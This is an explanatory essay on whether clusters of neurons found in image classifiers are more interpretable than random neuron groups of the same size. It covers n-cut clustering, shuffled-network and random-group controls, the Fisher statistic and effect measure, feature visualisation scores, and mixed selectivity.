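# Are the modules found in neural networks more interpretable than random groups of neurons of the same size?

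## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, whose behaviour depends on numbers set by a training procedure, not by a programmer. This makes a trained network hard to explain even when it works well. Several research groups have proposed methods that divide such a network into modules, which are groups of neurons or weights that supposedly do a job of their own. Finding a module takes little effort, but studying one takes time, which is well spent only if the module is easier to understand than a random group of the same size. The most direct test of this appears to be in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), which used image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

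### Neurons, weights, layers and activations

A neuron is a unit of the network that multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In many networks this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. With inputs of 3 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of zero, the activation is 0.5. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary with the input.

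Neurons sit in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last one gives the answer. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, a weight links every neuron to every neuron of the next layer. Many networks for images are convolutional instead. In these, a small grid of weights slides across the picture and gives one activation at each position, and the resulting map of activations is called a channel. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) and later work by Hod and colleagues treat a whole channel as one neuron. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on interpretable machine learning, says that early convolutional layers usually learn edges and simple textures, while later ones learn more complex features.

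There are far too many of these parts to explain one by one. Even the multilayer perceptrons that Hod and colleagues train on handwritten digits, which are tiny by current standards, have four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each. That makes 1,024 hidden neurons, with 65,536 weights between each hidden layer and the next. Saying that the whole network "recognises digits" is correct but doesn't explain how it does so.

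Researchers are therefore interested in something between the two. Filan and colleagues point out that someone who inspects a modular system can work out what each module does and then combine those findings into an account of the whole. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a UC Berkeley dissertation, argues that reading a network as a program with several steps seems to require parts that work independently enough to make sense in isolation. Researchers have found a few such parts by hand. Hod and colleagues mention a 2020 project by Cammarata and others, who traced how neurons that detect different parts of a car combine to form a car detector. Automatic methods for finding modules are an attempt to find such parts faster.

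### Clustered, specialised and interpretable

The word "modular" covers at least three different claims about a network.

A network is *clustered* if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Filan and colleagues call this property clusterability and define it from the weights alone, so a researcher can check it without running the network. The groups are *specialised* if each does a distinct job, and *interpretable* if a person can say what that job is.

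Authors differ on which of these they mean. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity by patterns of connection. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reserves the word for very pronounced specialisation, where a given function consistently uses only one part of the system. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of Filan and colleagues' paper, states in a footnote that it uses "clusterable" and "modular" more or less interchangeably. This is harmless in a paper that measures only connections, but a reader who takes "modular" in the functional sense will conclude more than was measured. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish structural from functional modularity and warn that structural modularity does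 not necessarily reveal what the modules do.

Suppose a small network grades fruit from photographs and has two hidden layers of six neurons each. Neurons 1 to 3 of the first layer connect to neurons 1 to 3 of the second with weights of size 1, and neurons 4 to 6 connect to neurons 4 to 6 in the same way. Every link between the two halves has a weight of size 0.05. The connections inside each half add up to 9, while the eighteen cross links add up to 0.9, so the network is clustered by any reasonable measure. But suppose also that both halves receive the whole photograph, and that training happened to give them the same weights from the input. Then both halves compute the same mixture of colour and outline, and neither has a distinct function.

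The weights could instead be set so that the halves divide the work. One half determines the grade whenever a certain weighted sum of forty scattered pixels is above zero, and the other half determines it in all other cases. The halves are clearly specialised, because switching off either one makes the network fail on that half's share of the photographs and grade the others as before. But a person comparing the two sets of photographs would find apples and pears, ripe and bruised, in both, and could not say what separates them. A person could name the two jobs only if the halves did something recognisable, such as one measuring colour and the other outline.

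Groups of neurons can also be interpretable without forming clusters in the weights. A network might have one set of neurons for colour and another for outline, with strong weights throughout the connections between them. Each set's function would be easy to name, but a method that looks for clusters in the weights would miss both sets.

What counts as a distinct job is also debatable. Béna and Goodman take four properties from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of modules in the mind. A module carries out a sub-function of some larger function, it responds only to certain kinds of input, damage to it leaves other modules working, and it has limited access to outside information. Researchers can record activations to check what a module responds to, but they have to damage the module to find out whether the others keep working.

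Hod and colleagues' term, local specialisation, combines specialisation and interpretability. It means the degree to which particular groups of neurons carry out sub-tasks that a human can comprehend. Testing comprehension directly would require people to examine every group, which doesn't scale, so they measured two proxies. *Importance* is how much removing the group lowers the network's accuracy. *Coherence* is how consistently the group's neurons respond to the same features of the input. They acknowledge that neither proxy guarantees that people can understand the group. In the fruit network, for example, the half that works on scattered pixels would score well on importance, because without it the network fails on that half's whole share of the photographs, but people still wouldn't understand what it does.

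### Three ways to examine a group

Feature visualisation makes an image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, *Feature Visualization*, 2017). The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the goal as x* = arg max a(x), where x is an image and a(x) is the activation it produces, and notes that the activation can be that of a group of neurons as well as a single one.

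Ablation means switching off a group of neurons or weights and measuring the change in behaviour. Because the researcher intervenes, the result is evidence about causes, whereas recording activations shows only correlations, as Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Toward Transparent AI*. In the strictest form, which comes from neuroscience and is called double dissociation, removing part A harms task A but not task B, and removing part B harms task B but not task A.

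A task mask starts from a task rather than a group of neurons. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) freeze a trained network and learn whether to keep or remove each weight, so that the network still performs one chosen task without the weights it doesn't need. The remaining weights are the module for that task.

### Why the comparison is with a random group

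Suppose that feature visualisation of a module produces an image with something like feathers in it, and that ablating the module lowers accuracy by four percentage points. Neither finding is much evidence yet that the module is interpretable. Feature visualisation produces some image for any group of neurons, and people are good at seeing things in images. Olah and colleagues report that even random directions in a layer's activation space, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of its neurons, often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. Ablating any large enough set of neurons will also lower accuracy.

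Differences in group size make this worse. The visualisation score that Hod and colleagues use is the total activation that the optimised image produces in the group, so it tends to grow with the number of neurons. If an image drives ten closely related neurons to 3 each, the group scores 30, but a group of forty unrelated neurons scores 40 even if each reaches only 1. In an ablation test, removing 60 of a layer's 64 channels would badly impair almost any network, whatever those 60 were doing.

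Dividing the damage by the number of neurons removed would not fix the ablation test, because damage need not rise in proportion to size. Networks can contain what Räuker and colleagues call frivolous neurons, which a researcher can remove or merge with others without harming the network's performance. Removing a few neurons may therefore do no damage, even if removing a few more would do a great deal.

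The simplest remedy is to take the same measurement for random groups of the same size. A random group has as many neurons as the module, drawn at random from the same layer. The layer has to match because, as Hod and colleagues note, layers at different depths tend to develop different representations. They call such groups the natural control condition, and their pipeline ranks every module against a set of them. In the example above, if accuracy drops by three to five points for random groups of that size, the module's four-point drop is ordinary. If it drops by less than one point for all of them, the module is unusual and deserves a closer look.

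Comparison with a random baseline matters beyond the study of modules. Räuker and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often mistake hypotheses for conclusions, and that very plausible explanations often fail simple sanity checks. They list such comparisons among the remedies.

Filan and colleagues use a different control because they ask whether the network as a whole is clustered. Any unevenness among the weights produces some clustering by itself, so they compare the trained network with shuffled networks, copies in which they have permuted the weights within each layer. This keeps each layer's set of weights but destroys their arrangement. A network could be much more clustered than all its shuffled copies and still contain clusters that are no more interpretable than random groups, so a positive result on the shuffling test doesn't answer the question about modules.

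### Mixed selectivity

Comparing modules with random groups of neurons assumes that a group of neurons is a sensible thing to test, which is open to doubt. Olah and colleagues show a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars, and they take such examples as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. If one neuron has several unrelated roles, it is unclear which module it belongs in.

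Neuroscientists met the same difficulty in brains. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, trace the term *mixed selectivity* to work by Rigotti and others on the prefrontal cortex, where it described a single neuron's capacity to encode a combination of variables. The mixture varies from neuron to neuron, so neurons form a continuous spectrum rather than distinct categories, and a neuron devoted to one feature is rare. A method that sorts such a population into groups will still return groups, but the boundaries will be a product of the method. Vaccari and colleagues caution that a neuron that seems to respond to one feature may be a mixed neuron that nobody has tested on enough others.

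Csordás and colleagues mask weights rather than neurons partly because of a related worry. Two functions can use the same neurons but rely on different weights, in which case the neurons do little more than carry signals.

Mixed selectivity does not rule out modules. Suppose one neuron in the fruit network has the activation c + s and another has c − s, where c measures colour and s measures outline. Removing either neuron damages both judgements, and no assignment of the two neurons to groups will separate colour from outline. But half the sum of the two activations is c, and half their difference is s, so a later layer can recover each measure exactly. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue similarly that researchers have conflated the claim that individual neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's computation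 is not modular.

In their view, the jobs may occupy separate subspaces. A layer's activations define a space with one axis for each neuron, and a subspace is a set of directions in that space, which need not line up with the axes. A network with mixed neurons isn't guaranteed to have such subspaces. Saha and colleagues note that a representation can be spread over many neurons without containing any subspace that supports one computation and not another. If such subspaces do exist, a test on groups of neurons can mislead, because the modules in a layer might do no better than random groups even though the layer's work divides cleanly along other directions.

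## How modules are found and scored against random groups

Hod and colleagues turn a trained network into a graph, cut the graph into clusters, split the clusters by layer, and compare each piece with random groups. The choice of graph or summary can change which modules look good.

### From a network to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and here each edge has a number for its strength. Every neuron is a node. In a multilayer perceptron, the input pixels and the outputs are nodes too. The graph of a convolutional network excludes the input, the output and any fully connected layers.

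They set the strength of the edges in two ways. One uses only the weights. The strength of an edge between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that links them. Two channels are linked by a small grid of weights, so the strength of their edge is the sum of the absolute values in the grid.

The other way uses activations. The authors run the network on a set of images and compute the Spearman correlation between every pair of neurons. This means ranking the images by how strongly they activate each neuron, then correlating the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if they are reversed, even if the relationship between the activations is curved. The strength of the edge is the correlation squared, so 0.6 and −0.6 both give 0.36. The authors use each neuron's total before the ReLU because the size of a negative total may be informative.

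The weight graph has edges only between adjacent layers, while the activation graph can connect any two neurons, including two in the same layer. Both graphs discard signs, so a neuron that excites a car detector and one that suppresses it can have equally strong edges to the detector.

The clustering covers either the whole network at once or one layer at a time with the layers next to it. Combined with the two kinds of edge, this gives four partitionings of each network.

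### Cutting the graph into clusters

A good partition keeps strong edges inside clusters and cuts only weak ones. Simply minimising the total strength of the cut edges doesn't work well, because the cheapest cut is often to separate one weakly connected neuron from everything else. The *normalised cut*, or n-cut, corrects for this:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total edge strength at each neuron, summed over the cluster, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice. A cluster of one neuron has no internal edges, so its term is 1, the highest possible value. Hod and colleagues multiply the sum by one half, unlike Filan and colleagues, but this doesn't change which partition is best. The numbers below omit this factor.

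In the two hidden layers of the fruit-grading network, the edge weights inside each half add up to 9 and those between the halves add up to 0.9. Each half has a volume of 2 × 9 + 0.9 = 18.9, so the n-cut of the two halves is 0.9/18.9 + 0.9/18.9, or about 0.095. Splitting the same neurons by layer gives an n-cut of 2, because every edge runs from one layer to the other.

Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut divided by the number of clusters as the probability that a randomly picked edge leads out of its cluster. We first pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edges at its neurons, with stronger edges more likely to be picked. The probability is just under 5% for the two halves of the fruit network and 100% for the split by layer.

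The example also shows why clusters in a weight graph usually span several layers. A cluster within one layer would have no internal edges. Two neurons in the same layer end up in the same cluster because they have strong weights to the same neurons in the adjacent layers.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem, in which a neuron's membership can be any number instead of a plain yes or no. It starts from a matrix A of edge strengths and a diagonal matrix D that holds the total edge strength at each neuron. With L = D − A, it solves

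Lu = λDu

and keeps the k solutions with the smallest values of λ. Each solution u assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. In the fruit network, one solution gives every neuron the same number, and the next gives +1 to one half and −1 to the other. Each neuron now has k coordinates, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts the neurons into k groups that lie close together.

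The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm returns k clusters whether or not the network has natural divisions. Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for their small and medium networks and 32 for the networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tried 8 and 12 clusters on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and the results were mostly consistent with those for 16.

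### Nineteen random groups for every subcluster

Each cluster is then split by layer into subclusters, which are the modules tested. Layer-by-layer clustering uses as many clusters in each layer as the network-wide method produced there, so that the two methods remain comparable. The tests exclude subclusters with only one neuron. They also exclude subclusters that contain a whole layer, because a random group of the same size would be the same group.

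For each remaining subcluster, they draw 19 random groups. They take the same measurement, such as the loss of accuracy after removal, on all 20 groups and rank the results. If the subcluster is no different from a random group, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of coming first.

So the test can't establish much about any single module. In a network with 40 modules, about two should come first by luck. The evidence has to come from many modules together, and the authors combine the results in two ways.

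### The Fisher statistic

The Fisher statistic uses only the ranks. A module in rank r, where rank 1 is the best, gets the percentile

p = (r − 0.5)/20

so first place is 0.025, second place is 0.075 and last place is 0.975. Low percentiles are good. For n modules the statistic is the mean negative natural logarithm of the percentiles:

F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

The value to expect from modules that are no better than random groups follows from the 20 equally likely ranks. It is the average of −ln p over all of them:

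−(1/20) × (ln 0.025 + ln 0.075 + … + ln 0.975) = 19.66/20 ≈ 0.98

The result is slightly below 1 because no module can get a percentile below 0.025. It would be exactly 1 if percentiles could take any value between 0 and 1.

The logarithm weights the top ranks far more heavily than the rest. A module in first place contributes 3.69 to the average, compared with 2.59 for second place, 0.74 for tenth and 0.03 for last. A few modules at the top can therefore raise the statistic well above 0.98 even when many others are near the bottom.

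To get a p value, the authors multiply F by 2n and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which is how the result would vary by chance if the percentiles were independent. The percentiles are at most approximately independent, because the modules of one layer divide the same neurons among themselves. But the authors point out that the coarse ranks make the test somewhat conservative.

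They trained five copies of each small and medium network and averaged the results, with a correction for averaging p values. Because they ran many tests, they also used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among significant results to 5%. In their data, a result needed a p value of 0.025 or lower to count as significant.

### The effect measure

Ranks do not show how far ahead a module is. The *effect measure* does, at least on average. For a module with score x, whose random groups have a mean score of μ, the authors compute

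2x/(x + μ)

and average this over all modules. If x equals μ, the result is 1. They chose this over the simpler ratio x/μ to avoid dividing by zero. If x is negative, which can happen when accuracy rises after a removal, they replace it with zero. The measure thus runs from 0 to 2, so one extreme module can't dominate the average.

The scale is easy to misread, because a value of 1.05 does not mean 5% above random. If E is the effect measure, the ratio of the module's score to the random mean is

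x/μ = E/(2 − E)

For 1.05, this gives 1.05/0.95, or about 10% above random. The highest value Hod and colleagues report is 1.379, for visualisation scores in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to about 2.2 times the random score. A value of 0.682 corresponds to about half the random score.

These conversions are exact for a single module but only a guide for an average over modules. The formula gives 1.5 for a ratio of 3 and 0.5 for a ratio of 1/3, which are equally far from 1. If half of a network's modules scored three times the random mean and the other half scored a third of it, the network's effect measure would be exactly 1, even though no module scored close to the random mean.

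### When the two disagree

Suppose that a clustering method finds 40 modules. Twelve of them rank first among their 20 groups, with a percentile of 0.025. The other 28 rank fifteenth, with a percentile of 0.725, which means that 14 of the 19 random groups beat them. The Fisher statistic is

F = (12 × 3.689 + 28 × 0.322)/40 ≈ 1.33

This is well above 0.98. Multiplying it by 80 gives about 106.5, and a chi-squared variable with 80 degrees of freedom has a probability of about 0.025 of exceeding that value. Modules no better than random would therefore do this well in about one network out of forty. Yet 70% of the modules did worse than the median random group.

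The effect measure depends on the scores behind these ranks. Suppose the random groups always have a mean score of 10, the twelve winners score 12, and the other modules score 8. The winners then get 1.091 each and the others 0.889, for an average of 0.95, which suggests the modules are slightly worse than random groups. If the winners scored 30 instead, the average would be 1.07, but the ranks and the Fisher statistic would be the same.

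Something similar happens in the real data. When Hod and colleagues clustered their CIFAR-10 networks by weights across all layers and removed the modules one at a time, the Fisher statistic for the loss of accuracy was 1.50, while the effect measure was 0.682.

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If every module in a network ranked eighth, each would rank above 12 of its 19 random groups, and the effect measure could easily be above 1. But eighth place has a percentile of 0.375, and −ln 0.375 is 0.98, the same value that chance produces. The Fisher statistic is therefore not suited to detecting a small advantage that all modules share.

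A significant Fisher statistic justifies the claim that the method found more high-ranking modules than luck would explain. It doesn't justify any claim about the typical module or identify which modules ranked high by luck. In the example, about two of the twelve winners would be expected by chance. An effect measure clearly above 1 justifies the claim that modules score higher than random groups on average, but this could reflect a small advantage across most modules or a large one in a few.

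Hod and colleagues count a high Fisher statistic as a positive result even when the effect measure is below 1, because it means the method has detected some specialised groups. That is reasonable for someone who will measure every module and study only the best ones, as they intend, but less reasonable for someone who studies a clustering method's modules without measuring them first. In the example, that person would have a 70% chance of picking a module that scores below the median random group.

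### The earlier test on whole networks

The clustering method comes from Filan and colleagues, who used it to compare whole networks with their shuffled copies. Their score is the n-cut of the entire partition, usually with 12 clusters. They made 50 shuffles of each network, or 100 for the ImageNet networks, clustered each shuffle the same way, and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than its shuffles.

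The results depended on the type of network and how it was trained. Multilayer perceptrons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) were reliably more clustered than 98% of their shuffles when trained without a penalty on large weights. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them, made these networks more clustered. Pruning, which here means setting 90% of the weights to zero late in training, also lowered the n-cut.

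Results for convolutional networks were less consistent. In small ones trained on the same two datasets, pruning did not raise clustering above the level of the shuffles. Medium-sized ones trained on CIFAR-10 were typically no more clustered than their shuffles unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning. But all six large networks trained on ImageNet, from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families, were more clustered than their shuffles.

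The number of clusters also makes a difference. Filan's 2024 dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, gives these mean n-cuts for pruned multilayer perceptrons trained on MNIST, with ten networks per row and 320 shuffles of each network:

| Clusters | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0 of 10 |
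| 2 | yes | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | no | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 | yes | 1.840 | 2.039 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | no | 4.556 | 4.710 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | yes | 4.222 | 4.712 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | no | 7.137 | 7.397 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | yes | 6.688 | 7.421 | 10 of 10 |

The effect disappears with two clusters, but Filan conjectures that it holds for any number of clusters that isn't too small or too close to the number of neurons.

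The differences are very consistent but not large. With ten clusters and no dropout, about 71% of the edge strength at a typical cluster leads out of it (the n-cut divided by ten), compared with 74% in the shuffled networks. With dropout, the figure is 67%. The networks are more clustered than chance, but their clusters are not separate parts like the two halves of the fruit network, where less than 5% of the edge strength leads out.

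In another experiment in the dissertation, Filan trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, too many for the network to memorise, none of the networks was more clustered than its shuffles. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels and were more clustered than their shuffles, to about the same degree as networks trained on real pictures. Filan concludes that clustering is a by-product of learning or memorisation. A network that has memorised arbitrary labels for noise presumably has no sub-tasks that a person could recognise, so clustering in the weights can't be good evidence of such sub-tasks.

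Another experiment gave evidence against the idea that clusters form because different regions process different kinds of input. Filan mixed MNIST with a dataset where the task was to count vertical lines in pictures. If each kind of picture had its own region, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either dataset alone, but its n-cut was between theirs. He cautions that the line pictures are artificial and that the result may not generalise.

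In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a neuron (and its bias) and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change what the network computes, but it does change the edge strengths and can change the n-cut. Filan's dissertation discusses this weakness, and he fixed the scale of the incoming weights when he trained networks for a low n-cut, since otherwise training could have lowered the score without making the network more modular.

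The basic finding may not hold under a different measure of modularity. According to a later second-hand account, Daniel Filan said that his team reran these experiments with another measure and found no more modularity than would be expected by chance. The dissertation's chapter on clusterability doesn't report this result, and every clustering score in it is an n-cut. Without the other measure's name or any numbers, the remark is weak evidence, but it is still a reason not to treat the n-cut results as settling whether these networks are modular.

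A network doesn't seem to need to be more clustered than its shuffles for its modules to beat random groups. Hod and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with dropout and a penalty on large weights, and they don't mention pruning. Filan and colleagues had found that networks of this kind were typically no more clustered than their shuffles. Yet when Hod and colleagues clustered the networks by weights across all layers, the Fisher statistics were significant for both the loss of accuracy and the visualisation score.

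### Grouping by inputs or by effects on outputs

Finding and scoring modules this way assumes that there is a correct way to group neurons and that a good method will find it. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested part of this assumption in *Clustering units in neural networks* by checking whether different definitions of similarity between neurons lead to the same modules.

Two neurons can be similar in what activates them or in how they affect the output. Suppose two neurons in the fruit network both respond to red patches, but one affects only the score for the top grade and the other affects only the score for the bottom grade. They belong together if we compare their inputs, but not if we compare their effects. The reverse is true of a colour neuron and an outline neuron that both affect only the score for the top grade.

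Lange and colleagues defined four measures of similarity between two neurons. The two input measures are how strongly the neurons' activations vary together across images and how similarly the neurons react to small changes in the pixels. The two output measures are how similarly small changes in the neurons affect the final layer and how much one neuron's effect on the network's error depends on the other. Each measure also has a version that adjusts for overall magnitude, making eight in total.

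For each measure, the method searches for the grouping of a layer's neurons with the highest modularity score, Q. Q is the share of all similarity that falls inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if similarity were spread in proportion to each neuron's total similarity. For four neurons that form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 otherwise, grouping by pairs gives Q = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Putting all four in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. The method also determines the number of groups, unlike spectral clustering with a fixed k.

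They trained over 300 multilayer perceptrons on MNIST, with different widths, depths and kinds of regularisation, and compared the groupings that eight measures gave for the same layer of the same network. The measures based on inputs mostly agreed with one another, as did those based on outputs, but there was little agreement between the two families. The researchers had expected all eight to give broadly consistent results. Because a layer might have several good groupings that differ in membership, they also computed Q under one measure for the groups found with another, which confirmed the split between the families.

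Training only slightly increased the agreement between the two families. Untrained networks already showed much of the agreement among the output-based measures, so that part can't reflect learning.

Dropout raised Q more than the other forms of regularisation did, especially for the input-based measures, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, which Lange and colleagues say has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout raised clustering in the work of Filan and colleagues. If so, some of that clustering is duplication rather than a division of labour.

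These networks were small and the task was easy, and the authors note that it isn't clear whether MNIST has a modular solution. They think the two kinds of grouping might agree better in larger models trained on more structured tasks. But their result held in the wider and deeper networks they tried, so agreement elsewhere shouldn't be assumed without checking.

Hod and colleagues' activation graph groups neurons by how they respond to inputs, while their weight graph mixes incoming and outgoing connections. They found no clear difference between the Fisher statistics of the two, but quite different groups can have similar scores. Feature visualisation depends on which inputs excite a group, and ablation depends on how the group affects the output, so a module that beats its random groups on one measurement may well fail to do so on the other.

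## Feature visualisation of whole groups

Hod and colleagues measure coherence mainly through feature visualisation. They make one image for each module and one for each of its 19 random groups, then compare the module with the random groups using two numbers computed from the images. The test takes little human effort because nobody has to look at the images, but it doesn't show whether a person would learn anything from them.

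### One image for many neurons

The optimisation uses gradient ascent. At each step, the software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the group's response and shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the response. Hod and colleagues take 100 steps with Adam, a standard algorithm that sets the step size for each pixel separately, using the feature visualisation package Lucid.

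The quantity they maximise is the L1 norm of the group's activations, which is the sum of their absolute values:

S(x) = Σᵢ |aᵢ(x)|

Here x is the image, i runs over the neurons in the group, and aᵢ(x) is the pre-ReLU activation of neuron i. In a convolutional network, a channel has an activation at every position in the image, so the sum also runs over positions. The visualisation score is the value of S for the final image.

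This might measure coherence because neurons that respond to the same thing get a higher score together than neurons that compete for space in the image. For example, consider two channels that each reach a total of 10 when the pattern they respond to fills the image. If both respond to vertical stripes, one striped image brings both to 10 and the score is 20. If one responds only to vertical stripes and the other only to horizontal ones, the two patterns have to share the image, and the score stays at about 10 however the optimiser divides the space.

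Because the score adds up absolute values, an image can score highly by pushing neurons far below zero as well as far above it. Suppose that one neuron responds to brightness and another to darkness. A bright image might drive them to +5 and −5, which gives a score of 10, the same as two brightness neurons at +5 each. But the ReLU turns −5 into zero, so the darkness neuron passes nothing on to the next layer. A viewer can't tell from the image which neurons it excites and which it silences. Ignoring signs is consistent with the clustering, which does the same, and two opposite neurons do carry information about the same feature, but it makes the image harder to interpret.

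Gradient ascent can also find fine patterns that affect the network strongly but mean nothing to people. Hod and colleagues reduce this problem by randomly shifting and rescaling the image during optimisation. For the ImageNet networks, they also rotate it. They add no penalty for unnatural images.

The second number comes from the network's answer when it classifies the finished image. The network gives each class j a probability pⱼ, and the entropy of these probabilities is

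H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 if all are equally likely. It is about 0.50 if one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each. Low entropy suggests that the group is specialised for a particular class, so a coherent module should have an effect measure below 1 for entropy.

### The scores of modules and random groups

Hod and colleagues ran the visualisation test on five kinds of network. They used ResNet18 only for the removal test, so they report no visualisation results for it. In the table, the number after "VGG" is the number of layers with weights. An asterisk marks a significant Fisher statistic, and the value expected by chance is 0.98.

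| Network and data | Grouping | Score: Fisher | Score: effect | Entropy: Fisher | Entropy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | weights, whole network | 1.32* | 1.003 | 0.92 | 1.105 |
| | weights, by layer | 1.21* | 1.024 | 1.23* | 0.931 |
| | activations, whole network | 1.34* | 1.020 | 1.15* | 0.997 |
| | activations, by layer | 1.36* | 1.026 | 1.12* | 1.011 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | weights, whole network | 1.10 | 0.998 | 0.93 | 1.026 |
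| | weights, by layer | 1.02 | 1.004 | 0.99 | 1.007 |
| | activations, whole network | 1.09 | 0.933 | 0.90 | 1.025 |
| | activations, by layer | 1.05 | 0.925 | 0.98 | 0.970 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights, whole network | 1.46* | 0.871 | 0.99 | 1.124 |
| | weights, by layer | 1.00 | 1.013 | 0.97 | 0.992 |
| | activations, whole network | 2.34* | 1.327 | 1.08 | 0.950 |
| | activations, by layer | 2.67* | 1.379 | 1.12* | 0.930 |
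| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights, whole network | 1.72* | 1.043 | 1.19 | 0.998 |
| | weights, by layer | 1.90* | 1.076 | 1.06 | 0.991 |
| | activations, whole network | 1.82* | 1.066 | 1.07 | 1.000 |
| | activations, by layer | 1.85* | 1.056 | 0.98 | 1.001 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | weights, whole network | 1.91* | 1.061 | 1.03 | 1.003 |
| | weights, by layer | 2.23* | 1.099 | 1.00 | 1.001 |
| | activations, whole network | 1.87* | 1.046 | 1.10 | 0.996 |
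| | activations, by layer | 2.01* | 1.081 | 0.98 | 1.004 |

The largest differences are in the CIFAR-10 networks, where groups based on activations score roughly twice the random average. Weight-based groups in the same networks are almost indistinguishable from random groups when clustered layer by layer. When clustered across the whole network, they have a significant Fisher statistic of 1.46, but their effect measure of 0.871 corresponds to scores about 23% below the random average. Some of these modules rank very high, but the typical one is less coherent than a random group of neurons.

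This contrast remains with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16. The activation-based groups then have Fisher statistics between 2.60 and 2.73 and effect measures between 1.345 and 1.364. For weight-based clusters across the whole network, the effect measure falls as the number of clusters rises, from 1.011 with 8 to 0.959 with 12 and 0.871 with 16.

The good results for activation-based groups are partly to be expected, because the method groups neurons whose activations are correlated across real images, and the visualisation score measures whether a single artificial image can push all of them away from zero. These are different measurements, but neurons with correlated activations are likely to score well. Neither measurement shows that the common cause of the activations is something a person would recognise.

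That can't be the whole explanation, though. In the small convolutional networks, activation-based groups score about 13% below random groups. In the ImageNet networks, weight-based groups score about as well as activation-based ones, although they are found without using activations. The difference from random groups is significant for all eight combinations of ImageNet network and grouping method, with effect measures from 1.043 to 1.099, or scores about 9% to 22% above random. These ImageNet results are the best evidence in the table that clusters in the weights contain related neurons. The advantage is modest, however, and some of it could come from near-duplicate neurons or from neurons with unusually large activations.

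The ImageNet results support Hod and colleagues' description of their modules as reliably coherent on the visualisation score. The description is too strong for the small convolutional networks, where no grouping method gave a significant result. In the multilayer perceptrons, all four Fisher statistics are significant, but the average advantage is at most about 5%.

Output entropy almost never separates modules from random groups. Only four of the twenty Fisher statistics are significant. Three of these are in the multilayer perceptrons, and one of the four has an effect measure slightly on the wrong side of 1. In the ImageNet networks, every effect measure is within 1% of no difference. Hod and colleagues conclude that the modules perform coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. This is plausible, since a group that detects fur or curved edges would be useful for many classes.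 But the entropy result shows only that the test did not find specialisation by class, so the evidence for coherent sub-tasks comes entirely from the visualisation score.

### From a high score to human understanding

A group can get a high score without being comprehensible. If several neurons in the fruit-grading network all responded to the same scattered pixels, one image would excite them all, but it would look like noise. A comprehensible group can also get a low score. Suppose one neuron responds to round fruit, another to long fruit and a third to pear-shaped fruit. A person could easily say that the group responds to outline, but a photograph of one fruit can't excite all three neurons.

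Hod and colleagues acknowledge that the score is an unproven proxy for comprehension, and they recommend their method for choosing groups to study, not for identifying what a group does. The score's usefulness even for choosing groups depends on how much people learn from optimised images, which psychologists and computer scientists have tested fairly thoroughly for single neurons.

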